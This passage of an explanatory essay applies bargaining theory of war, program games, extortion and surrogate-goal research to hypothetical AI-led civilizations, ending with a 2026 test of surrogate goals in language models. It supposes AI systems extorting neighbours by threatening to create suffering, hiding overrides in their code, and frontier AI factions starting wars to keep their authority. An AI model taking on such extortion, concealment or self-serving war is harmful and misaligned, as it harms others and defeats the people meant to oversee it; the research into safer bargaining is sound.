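Hidden killers would also have very little time to stop such a neighbour. Suppose one is 1,000 light years from a civilization that starts expanding at half the speed of light. The killer sees the expansion begin after 1,000 years, and its weapon needs another 1,000 years to arrive. By then the newcomer has settled everything within 1,000 light years, including the space around the killer's home. The same is true at any distance of *d* light years, because the frontier reaches the killer after 2*d* years, just as the weapon reaches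 the place where the expansion began. Killers could prevent expansion only if they were close to almost every place where it might begin, or if they struck before it began.

This makes a universe dominated by hidden civilizations that destroy others unlikely if expansion is feasible and some civilizations want it. But it doesn't show that expanding civilizations will be peaceful when they meet, since each may attack because it can see the other growing.

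A hidden civilization reveals its position to witnesses when it strikes. An expanding civilization's position is already obvious to anyone its light has reached, so its strike instead reveals that it is willing to attack. This matters only if someone will act on the information.

Any punishment from a third expanding civilization would be slow. Suppose its frontier is 300 million light years from a war at the attacker's frontier, and both frontiers advance towards each other at 0.9 of light speed. Light from the war would reach the third civilization after 158 million years, and a laser beam fired in reply would take another 158 million years to reach the site of the war. But the third civilization could prepare for its own meeting with the attacker, whose frontier would arrive about 9 million years after the light. If a galaxy takes 5 million years to settle and fortify, as assumed earlier,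 the third civilization would have time to arm most of its border by then.

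## Why would two civilizations fight if both would gain from a settlement?

A war between two civilizations destroys part of what they are fighting over, so both could have ended up with more by dividing it beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war between human states. An explanation has to show why the two sides failed to find or keep a deal that both preferred, not just that a side might gain by fighting or that no higher authority would stop it.

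Suppose civilizations A and B both claim the same 1,000 galaxies, and the winner of a war would take them all. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose resources worth 100 galaxies, or 0.1 of the prize. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the prize to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war. B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Both sides therefore do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than by fighting.

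These divisions make up the bargaining range. It runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the losses A and B would suffer in a war, as fractions of the prize's value. Larger losses leave more room for a deal. The range also widens when the two sides value the prize less, because the same losses are then a larger fraction of its value.

Fearon assumes that each side has a true chance of winning a war, even if the two sides estimate it differently. He also assumes that they can divide the prize finely, and that neither would rather gamble for all of it than take a sure share equal to what the gamble would win on average.

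### Secrets and bluffs

If A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, B puts its own chance at 0.7, and each would lose resources worth 0.1 of the prize by fighting, then A will demand at least 0.7 of the prize and B at least 0.6. These demands add up to 1.3, so no division satisfies both. With the same losses from fighting, no settlement is acceptable to both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2.

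Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds of winning, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each may gain by exaggerating its strength, and the truth can be dangerous to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff expected even odds if Japan attacked at once. Japan had no way to correct the Russians, who wouldn't have believed a boast and could have used a full account of the Japanese plan to defeat it. A civilization that relies on hidden, scattered habitats would have the same difficulty, because proving that the habitats exist could show an enemy where to aim.

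A side may also hide how much it dislikes war. Suppose A knows the odds, but thinks there is a 60% chance that war would do B harm worth 0.3 of the prize and a 40% chance that the harm would be only 0.1. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will accept if the harm would be 0.3 and fight if it would be 0.1, and a war is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than 0.7, so A makes it and runs a 40% risk of war.

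B could announce that it has little to lose from war, but a B with a lot to lose would say the same. A signal is believable only if a bluffer wouldn't want to send it. Such signals, like moving forces to the border, can make war more likely. A civilization with several neighbours might also fight a war it expects to lose, to show the others that it is hard to subdue.

Hidden information makes war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

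Secrets are a weaker explanation for long wars, because fighting reveals them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites Fearon's later observation that rebels and governments usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Warring civilizations in neighbouring galaxies would learn about each other much more slowly, since each would wait millions of years to see the effect of a shot. They would learn much sooner at a border where settlements are only light years apart.

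### Promises that one side would later break

Two civilizations can fight even if they fully agree on how strong each side is. One reason is a commitment problem, where a settlement fails because both sides know that one of them will later have reason to break it.

Powell's main case is a shift in power. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war today, A's chance of winning will soon rise to 0.7, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the prize. If B waits, A will be able to expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 from war and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves B with at most 0.37.

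A would promise B a permanent share of 0.46, since the remaining 0.54 is more than the 0.45 A would get from an immediate war. But nothing would hold A to that promise once it was stronger. A could give B the entire prize until the balance of power shifts, but that isn't enough if the time before the shift makes up less than about 13% of the value B places on the whole future. B then attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it never expects A to attack.

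For sides that care enough about the future, war follows when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. Here, Δ is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1, so war follows because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 is greater than 0.1. A rise of less than about 11 percentage points would not have caused a war. Powell shows that an advantage in striking first works in a similar way, because a side that stops to negotiate lets its rival strike first.

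Mature civilizations may see such shifts in power mainly in newly settled galaxies. A concession could also shift power, if each galaxy B gives up helps A demand the next. But Powell's calculation suggests that small concessions needn't lead to war. When war destroys a tenth of the prize, a single concession has to raise A's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points to make fighting certain. One galaxy out of 100,000 would hardly do that, unless it held the only strong defences on a long stretch of the border.

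In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expects the two to disagree about who would win, because they have never fought, test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and an AI system's inner workings are hard to interpret. He also expects dangerous shifts in power, since AI capabilities keep growing and sometimes jump. Two old AI-led civilizations would also have no record of earlier wars with each other, but they should have less reason to fear sudden jumps in capability.

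Commitment problems can also arise inside one civilization. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of victory and war destroys a tenth of the prize. B expects 0.36 from war, so it would accept a settlement that gives A up to 0.64. Suppose the faction that rules A keeps 80% of whatever A holds if it stays in power and 20% if it loses power. Its chance of staying in power is 50% after a settlement and 90% after a victory. (These numbers are invented, but the structure is Powell's.) The best settlement is worth 0.32 to the faction and war is worth 0.40, so the faction fights, although A as a whole would get 0.64 from peace and only 0.54 from war. AI systems that command a frontier could have such a motive if peace would end their authority.

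Civilizations may also fight because staying armed in peacetime is too expensive. Suppose two equal civilizations each hold half the prize and must spend 20% of their income on defence for as long as the other exists. Peace is then worth 0.4 of the prize to each. A war that destroys a tenth of the prize gives each an even chance of winning the rest, which is worth 0.45 on average if the winner can disarm afterwards. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. This motive for war is weaker if the victor would have other neighbours, because it would have to stay armed. Disarming together would be worth 0.5 to each side, but each would need to know that the other had disarmed.

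### Prizes that cannot be shared

Some prizes may be impossible to divide. Two civilizations might both want the same black hole, or disagree about whether a practice should be allowed anywhere. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many human wars, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to avoid fighting over construction contracts.

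Powell goes further and argues that this is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, the two civilizations can hold a lottery with the same odds. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth only 0.5 and 0.3 after the costs in the first example. Even civilizations that love gambling enough to reject any ordinary division would prefer the lottery to war. They could base it on something neither controls, such as the flickering of a distant quasar. But the loser still has its weapons after the draw and may refuse to give up the prize.

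### When one side wants the other destroyed

The bargaining model fails if a side values fighting, and Fearon explicitly leaves out states that enjoy war for its own sake. An AI-led civilization could have such a goal. Suppose A values B's destruction as much as 400 extra galaxies and can destroy B only by winning. War is then worth 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.1 = 0.74 to A, which is more than the most B would give up to avoid it, 0.7.

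Two civilizations have much more room for a deal when one objects to what the other does than when it wants the other not to exist. A civilization that wants to reduce suffering, for example, could offer its neighbour territory or knowledge in exchange for causing less of it.

### What light delay does to a treaty

Distance makes it harder to check that the other side is keeping an agreement. Machines stationed in its territory could watch for violations, but a report from a shipyard a million light years behind the border would be a million years old.

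If B breaks a treaty a million light years from A, the news takes a million years to reach A, and A's response takes at least another million to arrive. Suppose B gains from cheating for those 2 million years, after which the gain stops and a permanent punishment begins. If B values each year a billionth less than the year before, the 2 million years make up about 0.2% of the value it places on its future, and cheating is worthwhile only if the yearly gain is about 500 times the yearly loss from punishment. If B values each year a millionth less, they make up 86%, and a gain of about 16% of the loss is enough. Patient AI systems could therefore keep agreements over distances at which impatient ones would cheat. But patience doesn't prevent cheating if B can use the delay to become too strong to punish.

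Deals are also harder when the parties can't act at the same moment, as Sandberg notes in the talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*. If A and B agree to swap territory, one has to go first and risk getting nothing in return. They could limit this risk by swapping in a hundred small steps and waiting for an answer after each. This would take 2,000 years if they were 10 light years apart, and 200 million years if they were a million light years apart.

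Sandberg expects little trade in raw materials, because shipping them so far would use up their value. Civilizations would more likely exchange information or services. Side payments could therefore be harder to arrange than they are for states, which can send money or goods. He says that flat borders with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies could prevent war, but he thinks mutually assured destruction stops working at large enough scales. Ruining territory before an enemy can take it lowers the value of victory and so widens the bargaining range.

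### Programs that read each other

AI systems might be able to make credible promises that states can't, because others could inspect the code that produces their decisions. Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two civilizations each get a payoff of 3 if both disarm and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by arming, so both arm and get 1. But each could instead submit a program that disarms if the other program's code is identical to its own and arms otherwise. If both submit this program, both disarm. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then arm.

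Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own. This is brittle, because two programs that would always make the same choices can fail to cooperate if one contains an extra line. Oesterheld's alternative cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally. Each earlier simulation copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

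This method suits first contact, when the two frontiers move so fast that the civilizations have time to exchange only a few messages. Each could send a program in its first message, and the other could run it locally as often as it liked.

Code could also solve the problem of shifting power. In the earlier example, A needs to promise B a permanent share of 0.46. If A could build that promise into every future version of itself, and B could check that it had, B would have no reason to attack before A grew stronger.

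### Revealing a secret on conditions

A civilization could use a program to show its intentions and still hide its strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies programs that also determine whether to reveal private information, such as strength, depending on what the other side's program will do with it.

In one of their examples, two countries are on the verge of war. Country 1 offers a division of territory without knowing whether country 2 is weak or strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country 2 would win all the territory with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.6 if strong, and that war would cause each side a loss equivalent to 10% of the territory. Offering country 2 50% of the territory would satisfy either type, while offering 20% would satisfy only the weak type. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer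 if it thinks country 2 is less than 60% likely to be strong. If country 2 is strong, it rejects that offer and the two go to war.

Country 2 has a weak point, and inspectors who measured its army would discover it. Country 1 would then attack there, so a strong country 2 would be worse off letting inspectors in than going to war. If it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it would do so, and silence would be a sign of weakness.

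With conditional revelation, country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1 has already committed, through its program, to make a fair offer and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 and country 1 gets 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. Advanced AI systems could need such an arrangement, because showing another system their full code might also reveal how to exploit them.

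DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Such outcomes include ones that waste nothing, so in principle two civilizations could avoid any war caused only by secrets.

The proof assumes that revealed information is verifiably true and that programs bind their owners. It also assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and share a source of randomness that they all trust. Two civilizations that began hundreds of millions of light years apart might satisfy none of these conditions. They seem especially unlikely to start with the same beliefs, since neither has met the other, or perhaps anyone else.

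### Merging goals

Two AI-led civilizations could also build a new agent that pursues both of their goals, and give it control of what they own. It wouldn't need to threaten or deceive either side to protect its share, because it would want both goals to succeed. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* uses the term "values handshake" for cooperation between AI systems that meet.

According to the same essay, Sandberg's talk includes stories of cooperation between civilizations with orthogonal, or unrelated, values. Such values can be easier to combine than similar ones. Suppose one civilization wants as much computing power as possible, and the other wants only to preserve planets where life began. If those planets make up 1% of the useful matter, a merged agent could give the first civilization 99% of what it wants and the second everything it wants. If both wanted computing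 power for different purposes, each galaxy would have to serve one purpose or the other.

How the merged agent divides the galaxies would depend on its instructions. Suppose each side's satisfaction rises in proportion to its number of galaxies, and the agent maximizes a sum that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. The agent would give every galaxy to A, because a galaxy adds more to the total when it serves A's goal. To get a 60–40 division, the civilizations would have to fix the shares directly or make each extra galaxy count for less than the one before. They would still have to bargain over the weights or shares before merging.

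### Hidden code and distant colonies

A civilization can send one program to its neighbour and run another. Even if it sends the real program, the neighbour sees only the code, not the machines that will run it. Inspectors could watch a particular computer, but they would have to rule out a hidden override and other computers elsewhere that could take control. The two sides might instead build a merged agent together from parts that both had checked, but this would help only with the resources they handed over to it.

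A civilization may also be unable to bind its distant colonies to a treaty. News of a treaty made at the border takes at least 100 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light years away, and the AI systems there may refuse to honour it. They would be less likely to refuse if they were faithful copies of the systems that agreed to it, since a copy with the same code and information should accept the same treaty. But the neighbour could inspect only the copies within reach, and would have to trust that the rest were the same.

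### Two fair rules that cannot both hold

Honest programs can still go to war if they use different rules for what is fair. In the first example, a settlement could give A anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose A's program divides territory in proportion to what each side already holds, which gives A 0.67, and B's program divides it in proportion to the number of minds on each side, which gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. If each program refuses less than its own rule gives it, the demands add up to 1.12 and the two sides fight, which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, though each would have done better under the other's rule.

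DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem supports many divisions without choosing one, so it doesn't remove this difficulty. The programs in their proof also punish any program other than the expected one. Two civilizations could therefore punish each other even if each one's program would have kept the peace with a copy of itself.

A could soften its rule by sometimes accepting B's division, but rarely enough that B gains nothing by insisting on it. B gets 0.45 if A accepts, 0.3 if they fight, and 0.33 under A's rule. A can therefore accept up to 20% of the time, which leaves at least an 80% chance of war if B insists. If war were so destructive that B expected to get nothing from it, A could accept up to about 73% of the time.

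Humans often solve such problems with what Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion. Goldstein gives the example of an island, where the water's edge is an obvious place for armies to stop, and worries that humans and AI would have few such points in common. In his illustration, two sides each get 0.4 if both limit a war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to hold back or not, both choices are worth 0.2, so neither is risk-dominant and a shared focal point could determine which one they choose.

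Two AI-led civilizations would at least share mathematics and knowledge of where the galaxies are, so both might think of an even split, or of a border along the empty space between two galaxy clusters. But their frontiers could meet in the middle of a cluster, and the stronger side might find an unequal split just as obvious.

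## How would threats and extortion work between civilizations?

Extortion means obtaining a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. For example, civilization B might threaten to fill a galaxy with suffering minds unless civilization A hands over territory, even though B has no interest in suffering. In a border dispute, both civilizations want the same galaxies, but extortion can involve something that only the target cares about.

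Deterrence also uses threats, but only to keep the target from changing things. If A warns that it will fire on anyone who fires on it, a neighbour can avoid the harm by doing nothing. In ordinary bargaining, B's alternative to a deal is something B would do anyway. If B plans to take apart a star cluster for fuel and A wants the cluster left intact, A can pay B to find fuel elsewhere, and both gain.

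One way to tell extortion from bargaining is to ask what B would do if A didn't exist. B would still take the stars apart, but it wouldn't create the suffering. The answer isn't always clear, because B could start using up stars it doesn't need so that A will give it something to stop. Deterrence and extortion are hard to separate when ownership is in dispute. If A and B both claim a galaxy, each can describe its own threats as defence and the other's as extortion.

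### Harm inside the threatener's own territory

A strong defence doesn't protect A from B's threat to create suffering, because B can do this on its own computers, in its own galaxies, without sending anything across the border. A could stop it only by invading, and then B would have the defender's advantage.

A's vulnerability depends on its values. If A cares only about how many galaxies it holds, nothing B does at home can hurt it. If A wants there to be as many happy minds as possible, wherever they live, B can threaten to eliminate its own happy minds, but A would lose at most those that B would otherwise have had. If A wants to prevent suffering everywhere, the harm B can threaten grows with B's resources. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) describes threats as an important source of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed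 on Earth.

### What a threat needs

To extort A, B has to know what A wants to prevent. B might work this out by watching A's galaxies, or A might reveal it. If A opens its code to reach a settlement, it also shows B what it most wants to prevent, unless it can use the conditional revelation that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose.

B also needs a good enough chance that A will give way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B demands 100 galaxies. Carrying out the threat would use up resources worth 50 galaxies to B, and A would consider the result as bad as losing 300. If A gives way with probability *p*, and B always carries out the threat when A refuses, B's average gain is

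100*p* − 50(1 − *p*).

B gains on average when *p*, the chance that A gives in, is above one third. If *p* is 60%, B's average gain is 40 galaxies and A's average loss is the equivalent of 180. If carrying out the threat used only 5 galaxies' worth of resources, B would gain on average whenever *p* was above about 5%. Threats that take few resources to carry out can therefore be worth making even against a target that rarely gives in.

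Finally, A has to believe the threat. A knows that once it has refused, B would save 50 galaxies' worth of resources by backing down. B could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to machines that it can't recall. B might also want to protect its reputation with other neighbours, although news of its firmness might take tens of millions of years to reach them.

### Why a threat might be carried out

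If each side knew how the other would respond, B would never make a threat that A was going to refuse. But B may misjudge A's resolve. In the example, B may expect A to give way 60% of the time even though A's systems always refuse. If B carries out the threat, A suffers harm equivalent to losing 300 galaxies, B uses up 50, and neither side gains anything.

Machines that carry out a threat automatically make it more believable, but they also remove the chance to correct a mistake. They might create the threatened suffering because A's surrender arrived late or because they failed to recognize it.

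Both sides may also try to commit first, a problem game theorists study with the game of Chicken. This version is from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other side stands firm | Other side yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand firm** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A side that visibly commits to standing firm gets 5, because the other side's best response is to yield. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each stands firm with probability 1/6, so they clash one time in 36.

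*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) describes such a race between AI systems. Each can build a successor that will always demand 60% of a disputed resource. Verifying what the other has built takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if it proves incompatible with the other's, but it might expect its rival to exploit that promise by demanding more.

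At first contact, neither side can verify the other's commitments until light has traveled between them. If two AI-led civilizations fix their policies soon after detecting each other, each therefore chooses before it can see what the other chose.

### Refusing every threat

If civilization A never gives in to threats and civilization B knows it, B can only lose by threatening A, so it has no reason to start. This policy deters a civilization that wants galaxies, understands the policy and hasn't yet committed itself to a threat.

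Some threateners won't meet those conditions. They may have launched their machines before hearing of A's policy, or think A is bluffing. They may want to frighten a third civilization, or may like the harm they threaten. Suppose ten neighbours could each make B's threat. If A gave in to all ten, it would lose the equivalent of 1,000 galaxies and might attract more demands. If A always refused, it would lose 600 if two of them carried out the threat anyway, and 1,200 if four did. Leaving aside the extra demands, refusal is therefore better only if fewer than a third of possible threateners would go ahead anyway.

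Baumann also points out that a policy of refusal makes threateners worse off, which may give them a reason to punish any civilization that adopts it. He doesn't consider this decisive and thinks firm refusal might still be valuable.

A policy of refusing threats requires a civilization to recognize them. Baumann thinks threats are quite difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. A civilization might mistake a genuine offer for extortion and turn it down. In a border dispute, two civilizations that never give in to extortion could each see the other's demand as extortion, and then neither would yield.

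### Surrogate goals

A civilization could instead try to make threats harmless even if they are carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it first cared about. In Baumann's example, an agent decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. For A, the method would work as follows:

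1. A picks something harmless that nobody is likely to make by accident, such as these spheres.
2. A gives its AI systems the goal of preventing the spheres, and makes them respond to a threat to build spheres just as they would to a threat to create suffering.
3. A shows B that it has made this change.
4. B, which only wants galaxies, threatens to build spheres unless A hands over 100 galaxies.
5. A's systems give way as often as before. If they refuse, B fills some of its territory with useless platinum.

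The table uses the earlier numbers and assumes that B would spend 50 galaxies' worth of resources on either threat. A's losses are measured by its original values, under which platinum doesn't matter.

| | Threat to create suffering | Threat to build spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A gives way | 60% | 60% |
| B's average gain | 40 | 40 |
| A's loss if it gives way | 100 | 100 |
| A's loss if it refuses | 300 | 0 |
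| A's average loss | 180 | 60 |

With a surrogate goal, A's average loss falls by two thirds, and B does exactly as well as before. A still loses galaxies to extortion because the surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that B carries out.

The surrogate shouldn't interfere with A's ordinary life. Baumann suggests choosing something very rare, or making the goal dormant so that it matters only when someone makes a threat. The harm should also increase with the size of the sphere. A threatener can then raise the stakes by building a bigger sphere instead of adding suffering to the threat.

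### Getting the threatener to switch

In the table, B has no reason to prefer either threat, so it might still choose suffering. A could fix this by making the surrogate threat take slightly fewer resources to carry out. If building the spheres used 48 galaxies' worth of resources and A's systems still gave in 60% of the time, B's average gain would rise to 40.8. DiGiovanni suggests a small advantage like this, which could be larger if the threatener isn't sure that the target will take the surrogate seriously.

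A could also make its systems less likely to give in to threats to cause suffering. But if B didn't understand the surrogate goal and made such a threat anyway, A would be more likely to refuse and suffer the harm.

The surrogate goal helps A only if B believes A has adopted it. Otherwise, B will keep threatening suffering, and A will be about as badly off as before. Once A has adopted the goal, it has a reason to hide it, because its systems now try to avoid threats to build spheres. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it, and suggests that designers could give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start.

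### How exact the match must be

The method works properly only if A's systems respond to threats about spheres in the same way as threats of suffering. If they gave in to threats about spheres only 50% of the time, B would gain an average of 25 from such threats and would go back to threatening suffering.

If they gave way 70% of the time, B would switch, but extortion would become more profitable. Suppose another civilization, C, would use up 200 galaxies' worth of resources by carrying out either threat. When A gives way 60% of the time, C would lose 20 galaxies on average by threatening A, so it doesn't. At 70%, C would gain 10 on average, so it would threaten A.

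A can't easily get this balance right, because it may not know how much B would lose from each threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener with private knowledge of these losses, including those from damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties. Other civilizations might punish B for creating suffering but not for creating a pile of platinum. B would then lose less from threats against the surrogate and find them more attractive. Baumann's earlier post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles to surrogate goals.

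Surrogate goals may also fail when several targets share the same values. If three civilizations want to prevent suffering, and each would give up 100 galaxies to do so, B can demand 300 galaxies with one threat. If they adopt three different surrogates, B can demand only 100 galaxies by threatening any one of them, so it may still prefer to threaten suffering. The three could all adopt the same surrogate, but they would have to agree on it, possibly across hundreds of millions of light years.

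Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. It now really cares about platinum, so it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate or to delete it. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its current goals. Or it could leave its goals alone and adopt a policy of treating certain threats as serious, because it expects this policy to serve its original goals best.

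### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

In one example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each country has a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If both representatives demand the desert and send armies, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries don't know how their representatives will choose, and don't want to guess.

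The countries could instead forbid both representatives to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives would then face a choice equivalent to the original one, so they should make the same decisions, but nobody would die if both made demands. Each country would give these instructions only if the other did too, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

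Oesterheld and Conitzer must assume that representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is harder to guarantee with real AI systems, which may notice that the new clash is harmless and so play it differently.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to Chicken. In their example, the second side can also concede everything, which gives the first side 8 and the second side 0. The second side would never choose this on its own, because yielding always gives it more. But the total of 8 is higher than the 6 the two sides can get any other way, so both could benefit if the first side paid the second part of its gain.

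To use this, they first commit to the actions and payments that will follow each result. They then play Chicken with tokens, each secretly writing down "stand firm" or "yield" before they reveal their choices together.

| Tokens (first side, second side) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Firm, yield | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Yield, firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
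| Yield, yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the tokens are "firm, yield", the second side concedes everything and the first pays back 3. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both sides have the same reasons as before to stand firm or yield. Neither side does worse in any row, and they don't have to agree on who would have won the original game.

Payments alone can't produce such an improvement in this game without the extra option. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a contract that pays the outsider 24 units if both tokens say "firm" and nothing otherwise. The two sides would fund the payment from what they save by avoiding the real clash. An outsider who expected both tokens to say "firm" one time in 36 would pay up to two thirds of a unit for the contract. A third civilization could buy it in principle, but payments between civilizations might take millions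 of years.

### Would each side agree?

An improvement that benefits everyone can still fail if one side fears that the other will take advantage of it. Suppose two equally strong civilizations, A and B, dispute a prize. War would destroy 40% of it, so war is worth 0.3 of the prize to each. A can demand 0.55, which B will certainly accept, or 0.7, which B will accept half the time and otherwise go to war over. The higher demand gives A an average of 0.5, so A demands 0.55 and B gets 0.45.

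Now suppose A and B agree to simulate the war if bargaining fails and to accept the result. Nothing is destroyed, so failure is worth 0.5 to each. B also promises to respond to demands just as it would if the war were real. The higher demand now gives A an average of 0.6, so A makes it, and B's average falls from 0.45 to 0.40 even though conflict no longer destroys anything.

DiGiovanni's remedy is for B to take part only if A makes the same demand it would have made if B had stayed out. Some researchers want the stricter condition that A make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B would stay out. A could meet the first condition but not the second. For example, if A expects B to take part, it might demand 60% whether or not B actually does, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known B would stay out.

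*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that bargain as they otherwise would and propose a less harmful outcome only if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni illustrates this with two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With the new programs, both still make these demands, but if they fail to agree, they fight for control without the doomsday device.

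The 2024 paper gives conditions under which each side would choose to use such a program. The sides must commit at the same time, and each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. They must also expect that a rival who refuses to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. Because of light delay, two civilizations could plausibly commit without seeing each other's choices, but verification is much harder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards. Such promises might suit settlements a few light years apart better than distant galaxies.

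The sides also have to choose the same improvement, and they may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine options per player. Token agreements with payments produced improvements far more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But allowing payments tended to make the choice between improvements harder, because payments let each side try to claim more of the gain.

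DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solve this problem by having each side accept a set of possible improvements. DiGiovanni explains that neither side ends up worse off than if it had fully met the other's demand. An agent can safely offer this because a rival that holds out for it does no better than if its demand had been fully met.

### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. For example, if someone threatened to burn $100 unless the model's user closed an advertising campaign, the model was supposed to respond as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user.

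The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, which they did with GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios, keeping 32 for testing. The third split the task into three separate conversations. The model first detected whether someone was threatening to burn money, then rewrote the scenario with an ordinary threat. It then answered the rewritten version without knowing about the surrogate goal, so that knowing the threat was harmless couldn't make it give in less often. The fourth method was the same as the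 third, except that they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the models' usual responses most closely, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had started trying to save money from fire in general. Under the three-step method, the models' chance of acting to save the money changed by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they didn't.

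These results show that existing techniques can produce fairly exact matching in simple cases. The models could only give in or refuse, and each scenario had an obvious substitute for the original threat. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers changed the prompts to get more varied behaviour. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might behave differently.

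The experiment had no AI in the role of the threatener, so it couldn't test whether one would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. DiGiovanni plans to test whether models make hasty commitments that would later rule out safe Pareto improvements. He reports that, in his informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject even when given substantial background material.

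## Would unaligned AI civilizations be more prone to conflict than human-aligned ones?

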